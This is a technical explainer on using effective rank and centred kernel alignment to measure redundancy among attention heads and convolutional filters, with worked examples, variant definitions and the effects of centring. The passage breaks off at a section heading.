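# Effective rank and centred kernel alignment as measures of redundancy among attention heads and filters

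## Heads, filters and four meanings of redundancy

Researchers use effective rank and centred kernel alignment (CKA) to judge how much duplicate work a trained neural network contains, computing both from the network's activity. Most networks have layers of parallel parts. A layer may contain dozens of attention heads in a language model, or hundreds of convolutional filters in an image model. Ordinary training includes no term that makes these parts do different work, and many end up with similar outputs. Effective rank measures how many directions a table of outputs effectively uses. CKA measures how similar two such tables are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

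Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, named three uses for such a diagnosis: understanding models, making them smaller and designing better architectures. Making models smaller is the most tangible use. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to halve the memory a language model needs for earlier tokens by storing the data of some heads and recomputing the rest from it. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone trying to understand a model may work out what one head does, miss that four others do the same, and so misinterpret the layer. In architecture design, Shin, Kim and Park (2026), in *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2*, found a low effective rank among the heads of Mamba2, a language-model architecture, and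 took the higher effective rank of their own design as evidence of a "more expressive and less redundant filter bank". Whether that inference holds depends first on what "redundant" means.

### What one head or filter computes

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head moves information between these vectors. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the inner product of one token's query with the keys of the tokens, divides by the square root of the key length d, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's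 output for that token is the average of the values under those weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, the output is 0.7v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃. For all tokens at once:

head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The original transformer had token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, each with an output of 64 numbers. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix, the output projection. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is equivalent to splitting the output projection into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block, and adding the results. So a head can have a large output and still contribute almost nothing, if its block is close to zero along the directions that the output uses.

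A convolutional filter is simpler than an attention head. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a small grid of learned weights, called a kernel, slides across the input. At each position, the filter multiplies each weight by the input number beneath it and adds the products. For example, sliding the kernel (−1, 1) over the sequence 3, 3, 7, 7 gives 0, 4, 0, which is nonzero only at the jump. If the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, the filter has a separate kernel for each channel and adds their results, so it still produces one number per position.

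State-space models process a sequence through a running memory. In the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, which introduced Mamba2, the memory h and the output y at step t are

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = Cᵀhₜ

where xₜ is the input. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives

yₜ = CᵀB xₜ + CᵀAB xₜ₋₁ + CᵀA²B xₜ₋₂ + …

If A, B and C are constant, the recurrence applies the same weights to past inputs at every step, which makes it a convolution. For example, if they are the scalars A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the kernel is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which smooths the input. Mamba2 computes A, B and C from each token, so the weights change along the sequence and there is no fixed kernel. Shin and colleagues therefore interpret each head as a filter that adapts at every token, and the heads of a layer as a filter bank, meaning a set of filters applied to the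 same signal. This interpretation is fair, but a Mamba2 head has a definite filter shape only for a given input.

"Unit" will mean one attention head, one convolutional filter or one state-space head wherever a statement holds for all of them.

### From outputs to a matrix

To study a unit, researchers run the network on sample inputs and record the unit's output at each token or image position. These outputs form the unit's output matrix, with one row per token or position and one column per output dimension. An attention head with 64 outputs, run on 10,000 tokens, gives a matrix of 10,000 rows and 64 columns. Mamba2 heads typically have 64 or 128 columns. A single convolutional filter has only one column, so for filters the more useful matrix is usually the whole layer's, which has one column per filter.

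Here is a unit with two outputs on four tokens, before and after centring. Centring subtracts each column's average, which is 5 in both columns.

| Token | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 1, centred | Output 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 1 |

Plotted as points, the centred rows for tokens 1 and 2 lie on the rising diagonal and those for tokens 3 and 4 on the falling one. These diagonals are the matrix's principal directions. The squared distances from the centre add up to 8 + 8 = 16 along the rising diagonal and 2 + 2 = 4 along the falling one. The square roots of these totals, 4 and 2, are the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each principal direction. Dividing the totals by the number of tokens gives variances of 4 and 1, so the rising diagonal accounts for 80% of the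 variation.

Rank is the number of singular values above zero, here two. If tokens 3 and 4 had both produced (5, 5), the outputs would have no component along the falling diagonal and the rank would be one. But if they had produced (5.01, 4.99) and (4.99, 5.01), the second singular value would be 0.02 and the rank would be two. Real outputs nearly always have at least a small component in every direction, so plain rank is a poor measure for them. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, gives a graded count instead.

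The uncentred matrix has singular values of about 14.7 and 2. Centring matters because the larger value mostly reflects the average output that every token receives, and depends little on how the outputs differ from token to token.

### Four meanings

A head may have 64 output dimensions while its outputs vary along only five directions. This is internal low dimension, a property of a single unit.

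Pairwise overlap means that two units have outputs with similar structure. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, measured something close to this in BERT, a language model from Google. They matched each head with the most similar head in the previous layer and compared their attention weights on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 24-layer BERT with sixteen heads per layer, the best match scored about 0.8, and roughly twelve of the sixteen heads reached 0.6. But a head's output also depends on the values it averages, so two heads with the same attention weights can produce unrelated outputs.

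In joint dependence, several other units together can reconstruct a unit's output, even if none of them resembles it much. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* gives evidence of this for keys, queries and values. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a linear prediction from one other head explained a median of 57% of the variance in a head's keys. Predictions from five well-chosen heads explained 76% on average. Before training, the average from a single head was below 5%, so the dependence develops during training.

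Dispensability is about consequences: remove the unit, and the model performs almost as well as before.

The literature does not distinguish these meanings by name. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, reserve "redundant" for joint dependence and call dispensable units "prunable". Dalvi and colleagues count both similarity and irrelevance to a task as redundancy. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) calls a head "causally redundant" if replacing its output barely alters what the layer passes on. It also adds a fifth meaning, calling a head "information redundant" if adding image or text tokens barely alters what the head contains.

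Four small examples show that the four meanings of redundancy are distinct. Suppose that units produce patterns of activity across the tokens, and that these patterns all have mean zero and equal size and are uncorrelated with one another.

In the first case, a unit with two columns writes the same pattern into both. No other unit carries that pattern, and later layers depend on it.

In the second, two units have ten columns each. Both write one shared pattern at triple strength, and each also writes nine patterns of its own, which later layers depend on, at single strength. Linear CKA, the cosine between the two units' centred tables of inner products between rows, is 81/90, or 0.90. But half of each unit's variance (9 parts in 18) lies in patterns that the other lacks.

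In the third case, ten units each write two patterns of their own. An eleventh writes the scaled sum of their first patterns into one column and of their second patterns into the other. Its output can be reconstructed exactly from the other ten outputs together, though it resembles each of them only slightly, and later layers use it.

In the last, a unit writes two patterns that exist nowhere else, and its block of the output projection is zero.

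| What holds | Effective rank of the unit | Highest CKA with another unit | Variance the others can rebuild | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal low dimension | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0% | Output changes |
| Pairwise overlap | 9.1 of 10 | 0.90 | 50% | Output changes |
| Joint dependence | 2 of 2 | 0.10 | 100% | Output changes |
| Dispensability | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0% | None |

Overlap and joint dependence can vary independently only when the overlap is partial. If two units have identical outputs, each can replace the other, so perfect overlap always implies joint dependence.

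### Describing outputs and removing units

The effective rank of one unit's output matrix measures internal low dimension. When the columns of all units in a layer are placed side by side in one matrix, its effective rank also drops if units overlap or depend on one another, but a drop alone is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Casper and colleagues count non-redundant units by the ordinary rank of such a matrix, with one column per unit. CKA compares two units at a time, so it can detect pairwise overlap but can miss joint dependence entirely, as with the eleventh unit above.

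Neither effective rank nor CKA can measure dispensability, because both are computed only from the outputs, and dispensability also depends on what the rest of the network does with them. In a construction from Casper and colleagues, a network has two exact copies of a unit, each with output u. If the next layer gives the copies weights of 1 and 0, it receives u, and the second copy is dispensable. If the weights are 5 and −4, the next layer still receives 5u − 4u = u, but deleting the first copy leaves −4u and deleting the second leaves 5u. The output matrices are identical in the two networks, so all effective ranks and CKA scores are too.

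An engineer could still delete one of those copies by resetting the other's weight to 1. Overlap and joint dependence therefore bear on what a rewritten network could do without, rather than what the existing network can lose. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that also applies to rewriting, though for whole layers and tokens. It compares the best possible predictions from two representations. Suppose the average cosine distance between the representations is below ε/2, and the best prediction from both together changes by at most α per unit of change in the first and β per unit of change in the second. The mean squared gap between the two separate predictions is then below 2(α² + β²)ε. Similarity thus limits the loss only where predictions change little as the representation changes. With α = β = 10, an average distance just under 0.005 permits a mean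 squared gap of up to 4, so the bound guarantees nothing for a target that runs from 0 to 1.

In real networks, too, similarity is only a loose guide to what can be removed. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, kept random subsets of the neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network, and trained a new linear classifier on each subset. They could discard 90% of the neurons and keep 90% of the full accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, they could discard only 20%. Yet as they discarded more neurons, CKA between the subset and the full layer changed in much the same way on every dataset. The readability of an attention head's pattern is no better a guide. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that some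 heads with readable patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

Whether a head counts as redundant under removal can depend on which other heads are removed with it. If two heads can do the same job, the network can lose either one but not both. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) faults early pruning methods for overlooking this by judging heads in isolation. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from colliders and found three pairs of heads with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.95. Masking both heads in a pair did less damage than the total from masking each separately, which the paper interprets as one head compensating for the other. Heads that could replace each other would show the opposite pattern, with little damage from masking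 either alone and a lot from masking both.

A network may even have plenty of slack but no dispensable unit. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks of various widths to imitate a fixed "teacher", and counted how many directions in the space of all weights they needed to recover a student's performance. The count rose by 10.8 per added neuron until the student was as wide as the teacher, and by only 1.7 per neuron beyond that, though each neuron still added 21 parameters. Three standard pruning methods, which delete single weights or neurons, left most of this slack in place, and the number of parameters that had to be kept continued to rise with width. The unneeded directions each involved many neurons, so deleting any one weight or neuron could not reveal them.

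## Effective rank and its variants

In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli proposed a version of matrix rank that changes smoothly rather than in whole steps. In signal processing, an engineer may have to tune a parameter until a matrix loses rank, but a numerical optimiser cannot tell from a whole number whether a small change to the parameter has helped. The usual workaround was to push one chosen singular value towards zero, which is very sensitive to noise, requires knowing the target rank in advance and ignores the other singular values. Roy and Vetterli tried both methods on a problem of locating diffusing sources. Both found the right parameter without noise, but once noise was added, the smallest singular value gave almost no indication of it, while effective rank still did.

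People who study heads and filters use the same formula to describe a matrix rather than to tune one.

### From singular values to a count

The calculation starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The Shannon entropy of the shares is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0, and the effective rank is e^H.

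Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the shares. Taking the exponential converts entropy into a count, because k equal shares of 1/k have entropy ln k, and e^(ln k) = k. An effective rank of 3 therefore means that the shares have the same entropy as three equal shares.

Roy and Vetterli's own example is a 4×4 correlation matrix. Its first row is 1, ρ, ρ², ρ, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right. It could describe four filters arranged in a ring, where each filter's output has correlation ρ with its two neighbours and ρ² with the filter opposite. For positive ρ, the singular values are (1 + ρ)², 1 − ρ², 1 − ρ² and (1 − ρ)². At ρ = 0.5:

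| Singular value | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.5625 | 0.324 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.314 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.314 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.173 |
| Total: 4 | 1 | 1.125 |

The effective rank is e^1.125, or about 3.08. At ρ = 0 it would be 4, and at ρ = 0.9 it would be 1.49. The ordinary rank stays at 4 until ρ reaches 1 and the four outputs become identical.

### Bounds and invariances

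Effective rank, e^H, is never below 1. Each share p lies between 0 and 1, so no term −p ln p is negative and their sum H is at least 0. Effective rank equals 1 only when exactly one singular value is nonzero.

The effective rank, e^H, also cannot exceed the ordinary rank r. H is the average of ln(1/p), weighted by the shares p themselves. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. With the same weights, the average of 1/p is p₁ × 1/p₁ + p₂ × 1/p₂ + …, which equals r because each nonzero share adds 1. Therefore H ≤ ln r and e^H ≤ r, with equality only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

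Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change its effective rank, because every singular value is scaled by the same factor, which cancels when the values are divided by their sum. Rotating the rows or columns doesn't change it either, because rotation preserves the singular values. An attention head's effective rank therefore stays the same if all its outputs are scaled by the same factor or rotated together.

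The invariance does not extend to rescaling a single column. A unit with two uncorrelated, mean-zero outputs of equal size has an effective rank of 2. Multiplying one output by 10 lowers the effective rank to 1.36. If the head's block of the output projection then divides that output by 10, the network computes the same function as before. So effective rank depends partly on how the network splits its scaling between one weight matrix and the next.

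Roy and Vetterli also proved that if A and B are both positive semidefinite, as covariance matrices are, the effective rank of A + B is at most the sum of their effective ranks. They left open whether this holds for arbitrary matrices, but a counterexample shows that it does not. The matrices A = diag(101, 1, 1, 1) and B = diag(−99, 1, 1, 1) each have an effective rank of about 1.18, while their sum, diag(2, 2, 2, 2), has an effective rank of 4. An attention layer adds up its heads' contributions, so two heads that each look almost one-dimensional can produce a sum with a much higher effective rank if their dominant components cancel.

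A cloud of points with an effective rank of 2 need not lie in a plane, as Del Giudice warns in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists. For example, singular values of 6.8, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.0, but the cloud they describe is long in one direction and equally thick in the other two, so no single plane fits it best.

### What the count means

Many formulas run from 1 to the rank, so the choice of entropy needs a justification. Roy and Vetterli take theirs from a result that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. Applied to the example, it concerns random vectors with four uncorrelated components whose variances are the four singular values. Multiplying together one component from each of R independent vectors gives 4^R possible products, of which only the K with the largest variances are kept. Campbell asked how large K must be for the lost share of the variance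 to vanish as R grows, and found that the R-th root of K approaches e^H.

A product's share of the total variance is the product of its components' shares. When R is large, nearly all the variance comes from products that use the first component about 56% of the time, the second and third about 19% each and the fourth about 6%. The number of such products grows roughly as 3.08^R, out of 4^R. Each vector contributes a factor of 3.08 on average, so Roy and Vetterli interpret effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions.

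In this argument the singular values stand for variances. That is right for a covariance or correlation matrix, but not for an output matrix, whose squared singular values are proportional to the variances. Suppose the four filters in the ring have standardised outputs on many image positions. The singular values of their output matrix are proportional to the square roots of 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and its effective rank is 3.72. The effective rank of their correlation matrix is 3.08. Both numbers follow Roy and Vetterli's definition, but only 3.08 has Campbell's meaning for the outputs themselves. The 3.72 is still a legitimate graded count, but it is computed from standard deviations instead of variances.

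*Style or Content?* (2026), which examines classifiers of writing style, credits Roy and Vetterli for its effective rank but computes the entropy from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, does the same. Both apply the original definition correctly to that matrix, because a covariance matrix's eigenvalues are also its singular values. But using the covariance matrix squares the singular values that would be used if effective rank were computed directly from the data matrix.

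Squaring the singular values increases the ratio between any two unequal nonzero ones. In the ring example, the largest singular value is 9 times the smallest before squaring and 81 times after. The effective rank computed from the squared values is therefore lower than the one computed from the unsquared values, unless all the nonzero singular values are equal.

### The variants

Most of the alternatives belong to one family, which Del Giudice derives from a generalised entropy due to Alfréd Rényi. The member of order q is

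N_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

At order 0 every nonzero share contributes 1, and N₀ is the ordinary rank. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches e^H. Order 2 gives 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), the participation ratio. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters and the result is 1/p₁. Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, set out the family twice, once with shares of the singular values and once with shares of their squares. For the singular values 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, the two versions give:

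| Measure | Shares of singular values | Shares of squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Rank (order 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy (order 1) | 3.08 | 1.92 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 2.56 | 1.49 |
| Total over largest (infinite order) | 1.78 | 1.23 |

The bottom right entry is the stable rank. The entries range from 1.23 to 4 "dimensions" for the same matrix, and would all agree only if its nonzero singular values were equal.

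Lower orders give more weight to small singular values. In the ring example, the smallest singular value contributes 15% of the entropy but only 1% of the sum of squared shares used to compute the participation ratio. A low order is therefore better for finding out whether a head has many weak directions, although it also counts more of any noise in them. A high order is better if only the dominant directions are of interest.

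Most authors compute the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, and so from the squared singular values of the data. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on rank. With three equal eigenvalues it is 3, and halving one of them brings it to 2.78. The participation ratio also equals r/(1 + c²), where r is the rank and c is the standard deviation of the nonzero squared singular values divided by their mean, so it falls below the rank only when those values are uneven. In the ring example c² is 1.69, and 4/2.69 gives 1.49 again.

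When computed from the same shares, the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential of the entropy. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives this from Jensen's inequality, which also bounds effective rank by r. *BenchScope* (2026), which estimates how many independent things a set of AI benchmarks measures, prefers the participation ratio because too high a count would inflate confidence in the breadth of the benchmarks. For redundancy, the exponential of the entropy is the more cautious choice, since a low count makes a layer look redundant.

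Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, here 6.25/5.0625. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), a paper on training methods, identifies it as the infinite-order member of the family on squared shares. It is the crudest of these measures because it depends only on the total and the largest value. Del Giudice illustrates this with two correlation matrices of four variables, one with eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0 and the other with 2, 1, 1 and 0. The ratio of total to largest is 2 for both, but the entropy version is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

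Threshold rank, which lies outside this family, counts the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. The ring example has a threshold rank of 4 at a fraction of 0.0001, 3 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.4. A related rule counts the directions needed to reach a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. In the ring example, one direction is enough for 80%, but 95% takes three. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists several such rules, including one based on the elbow where a plot of the singular values flattens out. A threshold is useful for separating real directions from rounding error, but it does not show how unequal the remaining directions are. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) reports it alongside an entropy version because the two measure different things.

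The differences are just as large in real data. Del Giudice analysed the scores of 617,180 Americans on 30 personality traits. The eigenvalues of a single correlation matrix gave 17.5 effective dimensions by entropy, 10.8 by participation ratio and 4.4 by the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, changing one word of a prompt raised the effective rank of the pooled answers by 3.4 to 4.6 and their participation ratio by only 0.9 to 1.1.

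The definitions nearly agree when a few directions dominate overwhelmingly. Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, computed four kinds of effective rank for simulated epidemics, ecosystems and other processes on networks. In most cases all four were 3 or less, out of a possible 51. Trained heads and filters may not be dominated by so few directions.

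### Centring

Centring a matrix before taking its singular values can change the result as much as changing the definition. The unit with two outputs on four tokens from the previous section had singular values of 14.7 and 2 before centring, and 4 and 2 after it:

| Version | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, singular values | 1.44 | 1.89 |
| Entropy, squared singular values | 1.10 | 1.65 |

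Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, shows that centring lowers the sum of the squared singular values by the number of rows times the squared length of the average row. The average output here is (5, 5), with squared length 50, and there are four tokens, so the sum falls by 4 × 50 = 200, from 220 to 20. Honeine also proves that each squared singular value of the centred matrix lies between two neighbouring ones of the uncentred matrix, which limits how much centring can change them.

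In this example the whole reduction comes from the first singular value, whose square falls from 216 (14.7²) to 16 (4²). Kim and You (2023) show in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* that this requires the average output to point along the direction in which the centred outputs vary most. Here both lie on the rising diagonal, so the second singular value does not change. When the average points elsewhere, the other singular values can change too.

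A large average vector usually pushes the uncentred effective rank towards 1, because one direction is then much larger than the rest. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found smaller effective ranks without centring for text embeddings, the vectors that represent whole answers. A researcher who doesn't centre the data may conclude that a head is nearly one-dimensional when it merely adds a large constant vector to every token.

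Centring can also lower the effective rank. Suppose a unit's outputs on four tokens vary only along the rising diagonal, with a singular value of 4, and their average lies 2 units from the origin along the falling diagonal. The average contributes 4 × 2² = 16 to the sum of squares, which gives a second singular value of 4 and an uncentred effective rank of 2. Centring removes the second direction and leaves an effective rank of 1. Redundancy concerns how outputs vary from token to token, so the centred figure is normally the relevant one.

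### One name for different quantities

Two 2026 papers on attention use the name "effective rank" for different quantities. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained small networks with and without attention on artificial sequences. They apply Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula to unsquared singular values. For sequences with only short-range structure, they report an effective rank of about 1.8 in a network without attention whose internal vectors had 64 numbers. In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-Next, a language model in which many heads compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory matrix. They later used the results to decide which heads to prune. Their effective rank is a threshold rank, the number of singular values greater than 0.0001 times the largest.

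These definitions can give very different values. For example, a 128 × 128 memory matrix, the size in Qwen3-Next, might have one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.001. Its threshold rank would be 128, its entropy effective rank 2.45, and its stable rank 1.0001. A reader who mistakes the threshold rank for the entropy effective rank will think that the head uses its full memory, when almost everything in it lies in one direction. Sun and colleagues define effective rank as a count but later describe it as continuous, which is true of the entropy version but not of theirs.

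No conversion formula can make these values comparable, because the definitions can rank two matrices in opposite orders. A matrix with only two nonzero singular values, both equal to 1, scores 2 on every measure. Compared with the memory matrix above, it has a lower threshold rank (2 against 128) and entropy effective rank (2 against 2.45), but a higher stable rank (2 against 1.0001) and participation ratio. Values from papers with different definitions therefore cannot be compared, and a claim that one model's heads have a higher effective rank than another's is meaningful only if both values come from the same calculation.

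Other papers use different definitions. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a work on consciousness, uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio of squared singular values. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* uses "effective dimension" to mean the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. *MLoRA* (2026), on adapting trained models to new tasks, explicitly distinguishes its entropy-based effective rank from both the participation ratio and the algebraic rank.

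*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports two entropy-based ranks for every layer of seven video and multimodal models. It computes "RankMe" from the singular values of the raw matrix, and "covariance effective rank" from the squared singular values after centring each column and scaling it to unit variance. Because the two ranks differ in centring, column scaling and squaring, a disagreement between them cannot be attributed to any one of these steps.

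## Centred kernel alignment

Effective rank describes one matrix at a time. Measuring the overlap between two units requires comparing their output matrices. Comparing them column by column works poorly, because two heads can hold the same information in differently arranged columns. CKA instead tabulates, for each unit, how similar the unit's outputs are for every pair of tokens. Two units score highly if their tables match.

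### From choosing kernels to comparing layers

A kernel here is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity, not the grid of weights in a convolutional filter. Some learning methods classify a new input entirely by its kernel values with known examples, so they need a kernel that suits the task. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) proposed a way to check this before training. The kernel values for every pair of sample inputs form a table called a Gram matrix. If the two classes have labels 1 and −1, an ideal kernel would return 1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two of different classes. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the actual Gram matrix and the ideal one, with each matrix treated as a single vector.

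A cosine is sensitive to constant offsets, and *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) showed that this can make the measure misleading. In the paper's example, every input of one class sits at −1 on a line and every input of the other class at +1. The kernel multiplies the two positions and adds 1, so it returns 2 within a class and 0 between classes. This separates the classes perfectly, yet the added 1 lowers the alignment to 0.71 when the classes are of equal size. Once the features are centred, the alignment is 1 whatever the proportions of the classes.

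The effect is just as visible in real data. Cortes and colleagues measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy across a range of kernels on each of five tasks. For centred alignment, the correlation was at least 0.94 on every task. For uncentred alignment, it was lower on every task and fell to −0.45 on the splice task, where choosing the kernel with the highest uncentred alignment would have tended to pick a poor one.

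The Gram matrix of the centred features can be computed from the uncentred one by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry, then adding the average of the whole matrix. Cortes and colleagues considered subtracting only the overall average, as in an ordinary correlation coefficient, but rejected this simpler option because it does not centre the features.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied centred alignment to the layers of neural networks. They dropped the ideal kernel and computed both Gram matrices from layer outputs, mainly to test whether networks trained from different random starting weights learn similar representations. The formula works for any two output matrices whose rows correspond to the same inputs, so others could later apply it to attention heads. Statisticians had known its linear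 version since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

### Deriving linear CKA

Let X and Y be the centred output matrices of two units on the same n tokens. The inner product of two rows of X is large and positive if the unit's outputs for those tokens point the same way from the average, and negative if they point in opposite ways. The matrix XXᵀ holds these inner products for all pairs of tokens. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

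CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add", and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Take the two-output unit from the first section, whose centred outputs on four tokens were (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and call it A. Let a second unit, B, have centred outputs (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). Their Gram matrices are:

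| | A: 1 | A: 2 | A: 3 | A: 4 | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Token 2 | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unit A places token 1 opposite token 2, while unit B places it opposite token 4. Multiplying the matching entries of their tables and adding the products gives 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40. The tables have lengths √272 and √32, whose product is 93.3, so CKA is 40/93.3, or 0.43. All of the 40 comes from the diagonal, which is positive for any two units. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the ordinary estimate is too high on small samples. One reason is that the diagonal is a large part of the table when there are few tokens.

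Centring matters as much here as it did for effective rank. Unit A's average output was (5, 5) before centring. If unit B has the same average and neither matrix is centred, the cosine is 0.94 instead of 0.43. Without centring, two heads that mainly add a constant vector to every token would look like near-duplicates.

CKA also has a second form, which compares columns. The entry of XXᵀ for tokens i and j is the sum over columns a of xᵢₐxⱼₐ, and the entry of YYᵀ is the sum over columns b of yᵢᵦyⱼᵦ, where b indexes the columns of Y. Multiplying these and adding over all i and j gives, for each pair of columns, the same sum over tokens twice:

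⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = sum over all column pairs of (column of X · column of Y)² = ‖XᵀY‖²

Because the columns are centred, the inner product of two columns is n − 1 times their covariance. The factors of n − 1 cancel, so CKA is the sum of the squared covariances between the columns of X and the columns of Y, divided by the square root of the product of the same sum for X with itself and for Y with itself. In the example, the four inner products between columns of X and columns of Y are 6, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 40, as before.

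The numerator of centred kernel alignment is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues divide it so that the overall size of the outputs does not affect the score.

In the column form, the numerator is a sum of squares, so CKA cannot fall below 0. Like any cosine, it cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) states for a version that compares heads' weights. The column form also takes far less computation for heads. With 64 outputs per head and 10,000 tokens, XᵀY has 4,096 entries, while each Gram matrix has 100 million.

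Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that centring a table of inner products gives the same matrix as centring a table of squared distances multiplied by −½. Applied to the token form, this means that linear CKA depends only on how far apart each unit places the tokens. Linear CKA is therefore close to representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that compares tables of distances between responses. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) derives the exact link for a distance measure related to CKA.

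### Units with a single output

A convolutional filter has one column, so there is only one covariance to square:

CKA = cov(x, y)² / (var(x) var(y)) = r²

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two filters' outputs. A correlation of 0.5 gives a CKA of 0.25, and a correlation of −0.9 gives 0.81. The sign disappears, which suits the study of redundancy, since the next layer can flip a sign by changing one weight.

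A common summary for a layer is the mean off-diagonal CKA, the average over all pairs of different units. In the ring of four filters from the previous section, the four neighbouring pairs have correlation 0.5 and the two opposite pairs have correlation 0.25. Squaring these correlations gives CKA values of 0.25 and 0.0625, so the mean off-diagonal CKA is (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.0625)/6, or about 0.19.

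For single-column units, this average carries the same information as one variant of effective rank, the participation ratio of the correlation matrix. The squared entries of a correlation matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so for n filters with a mean off-diagonal CKA of m, the participation ratio is n/(1 + (n − 1)m). For the ring this gives 4/1.5625 = 2.56, the value in the earlier table. Reporting both numbers for a layer of filters therefore adds no information beyond reporting one. No such formula holds for heads, because each head has many columns that can also be redundant among themselves.

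### Which changes leave CKA alone

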